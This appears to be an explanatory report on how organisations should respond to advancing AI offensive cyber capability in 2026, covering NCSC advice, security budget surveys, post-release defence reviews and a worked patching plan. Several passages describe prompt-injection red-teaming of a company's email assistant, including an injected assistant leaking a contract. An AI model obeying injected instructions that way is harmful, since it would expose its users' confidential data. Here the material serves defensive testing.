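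On 1 May, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that AI would bring a surge of urgent software updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. He expected a "forced correction" of old weaknesses that software makers had put off fixing, Computer Weekly reported. He advised organisations to start with internet-facing systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* adds that the NCSC recommended automatic updates where possible and replacing equipment that no longer receives fixes.

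The advice became more urgent on 1 December, after two models had solved Zero Energy. Constantin reported that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The same day, the NCSC said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

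KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. The NCSC wants organisations to remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it, then patch what remains "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor it continuously. If an internet-facing system can't be scanned, patched or monitored, they should plan to replace or remove it, and assume until then that someone may already have broken in.

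This order makes sense because fast patching is itself risky. Suppose a company installs 40 urgent updates a year on its internet-facing systems, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of causing an outage. The chance of at least one outage that year is about 18% (1 − 0.995⁴⁰). If the company first takes half of those systems off the internet, it might need only 20 urgent updates, and the chance falls to about 10%.

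The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or its more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. This wording is looser than the fixed terms in the NCSC's formal assessments, so it doesn't give a probability. The NCSC did not treat Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

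Other governments have given similar advice. NCSC New Zealand tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in, to meet minimum security standards and to reduce the number of systems they expose to the internet, particularly administrators' login pages and old equipment.

Between April and December, the recommended controls hardly changed. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that the danger arose because attackers could now exploit old, tolerated flaws on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", Martin reported. Basic controls would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC had seen that autumn. Zero Energy had many of those controls and was still breached, so a company that already has them should focus next on detecting intruders and recovering from a break-in.

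### Budgets, tools and staff

Surveys from autumn 2026 suggest that companies are moving money towards AI security. In October, Zhang and Colby published a survey of 100 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Eighty-seven per cent expected to spend more on cybersecurity in 2027, mainly because of AI-assisted attacks and new risks from their own AI systems. Most of the extra money would go to tools.

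Zhang and Colby wrote for the venture capital firm a16z, which has an interest in the result because investors in security companies gain when people expect the market to grow. The 100 respondents are unlikely to be a random sample because they are an investor's contacts. Even if they were, the true share expecting an increase could be anywhere from 79% to 93%. Companies of this size may also behave very differently from one with 400 employees.

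In the survey, the seven most popular projects for 2027 all involved AI, and automating alert investigation got the most first-place votes. Respondents recalled that their top priorities for 2026 were managing vulnerabilities and collecting security logs. Both projects remain necessary in 2027, and some of the change may reflect how projects are labeled, since a vulnerability scanner that uses AI could count as an AI project.

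Security budgets as a whole were growing much less. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026) reported in September that AI had become the leading reason for new investment. Nearly flat budgets can be consistent with Zhang and Colby's findings, because they asked about the following year and reported how many companies expected an increase, not how large it would be. If 87 of 100 equal budgets grew by 2% and the rest didn't change, total spending would rise by about 1.7%.

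When a security budget barely grows, spending more on AI means spending less on something else. Suppose a company's security budget rises from £1 million to £1.02 million, and the share for AI rises from 5% to 15%. AI spending about triples, from £50,000 to £153,000, while everything else falls from £950,000 to £867,000, a cut of about 9%. The company could become less secure if it cuts backups or the staff who install updates.

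Large companies also raised planned spending on AI models that find vulnerabilities and on systems that monitor how employees use AI, according to The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*. Monitoring continues the move away from the bans of 2023, because a company that allows AI tools needs to know what staff put into them. This report and SecurityInfoWatch's are better evidence of the direction of spending than of its size.

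A tool that finds flaws helps only if someone has time to fix them. Suppose a team can fix 40 flaws a month in its own software, and an AI scanner raises the number it finds from 30 to 120. Unless the team also fixes flaws faster, its backlog will grow by 80 a month, and somebody will have to decide which flaws to leave.

This may be one reason companies are not planning to replace security staff with AI. In Zhang and Colby's survey, nearly half of the CISOs expected to employ more people in 2027, about half expected no change and only 4% expected cuts. The CISOs wanted to investigate alerts that might otherwise wait, test more applications and close vulnerabilities sooner.

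There is less evidence that companies have started to patch faster. Anthropic wrote in May that patched software was reaching users much more quickly, and cited a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches. That figure measures fixes released, not how soon customers installed them. KBY Technologies expects boards to start asking how soon after release a supplier's patches are installed on internet-facing systems, and suggests that teams measure this before boards ask.

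### Reviewing defences after each release

An annual review is too slow when a new model can change security advice within a day. After each major release, security teams can read the system card and any results from AISI or CAISI, then check particular defences. The test conditions matter more than the headline score: which version the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, how much computing power it had and whether anyone was defending the network.

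Constantin reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off between 10 and 13 November, a few days before the launch. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A company that uses one of these models for its email assistant still has to test the released product. Other companies can treat the rating as a warning of what attackers may have once open-weight models catch up.

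Teams can also run new models on their own code. Anthropic offers qualifying customers the tools its Glasswing partners used. These include one that maps a company's code and identifies likely targets, and a scaffold that scans the code, sorts the findings and writes reports. Cisco has published a specification to help other companies build a system like its own. Many Glasswing partners also check new code before they release it, which costs less than repairing software that customers already use.

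If the model behind the email assistant changes, the team needs to repeat its red-team tests, because the new model may resist old attacks but be vulnerable to new ones. The team should keep the assistant's permissions and the number of attempts the same so that it can compare the results. Small differences may still be due to chance. For example, three successful injections in 200 attempts before the change and nine in 200 after it would not be clear evidence that the new model is worse. The team would need to review all nine anyway, since an attacker might be able to use any of them to steal a contract.

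Writing the triggers down in advance saves an argument each time there is alarming news. The company with the email assistant could use a list like this:

| Trigger | What to review |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the assistant's model | Prompt-injection tests and approval rules |
| The assistant gets a new tool or folder | Attacks that use the new permission |
| A model solves a much harder cyber range | Risks the company accepted because attacks seemed too difficult |
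| An open-weight model matches a restricted one | Internet-facing systems, detection and recovery |
| A free AI attack tool becomes popular | The weaknesses that the tool looks for |
| CISA lists a flaw in a product the company uses | The affected machines, on the same day |

The list also needs a fallback date, perhaps once a quarter, because slow changes such as a growing number of forgotten accounts may never set off a trigger.

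### A worked example

Suppose the company learns that an open-weight model has matched one that its developer offers only to approved defenders. Criminals could then use a model this capable without getting past the developer's checks.

The head of security first checks what "matched" means. The institute started both models inside a simulated company network with no human defenders, so the result is most relevant to what happens after a break-in.

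The team then lists every system it exposes to the internet. It finds 22, nine of which don't need to be there. One of the others is a remote-access gateway with a security fix that came out two days ago, and another is an old file-transfer server that no longer gets updates. There is also a customer portal that the company wrote itself. The team chooses this order:

| When | Work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
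| Monday | Patch the gateway and check its logs | A break-in here could open the whole network |
| Monday | Disconnect the file-transfer server and look for signs of intrusion | No fix is coming |
| Tuesday | Take the nine unnecessary systems off the internet | This also reduces future patching |
| Wednesday | Replace any passwords left in code, and give administrators passkeys | Attacking agents try every password they find |
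| Thursday | Stage a break-in at night and time the response | The models were tested after initial access |
| Friday | Restore a working system from a backup | Some attacks will succeed |
| Next week | Scan the customer portal with the new model | Attackers can look for the same kinds of flaw |
| Next week | Repeat the attacks on the email assistant with a stronger attacking model | The assistant hasn't changed, but its attackers may have improved |

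The email assistant comes last because the news does not change its model or permissions. If it could send contracts to outsiders without approval, the company should move it to Monday and switch off that permission before testing anything.

Nobody looks at Thursday night's alert from the staged break-in until the next morning. An attacking model could have finished by then. This company would therefore benefit more from paying someone to watch alerts at night, with the authority to disconnect a machine, than from a second AI scanner.

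The scan of the portal then produces 60 possible flaws, and the developers can check about 15 a week. They start with those an attacker could use without logging in, whatever severity the model assigned. If one turns out to be serious and will take a month to repair, the company can put the affected part of the portal behind a login or switch it off in the meantime.
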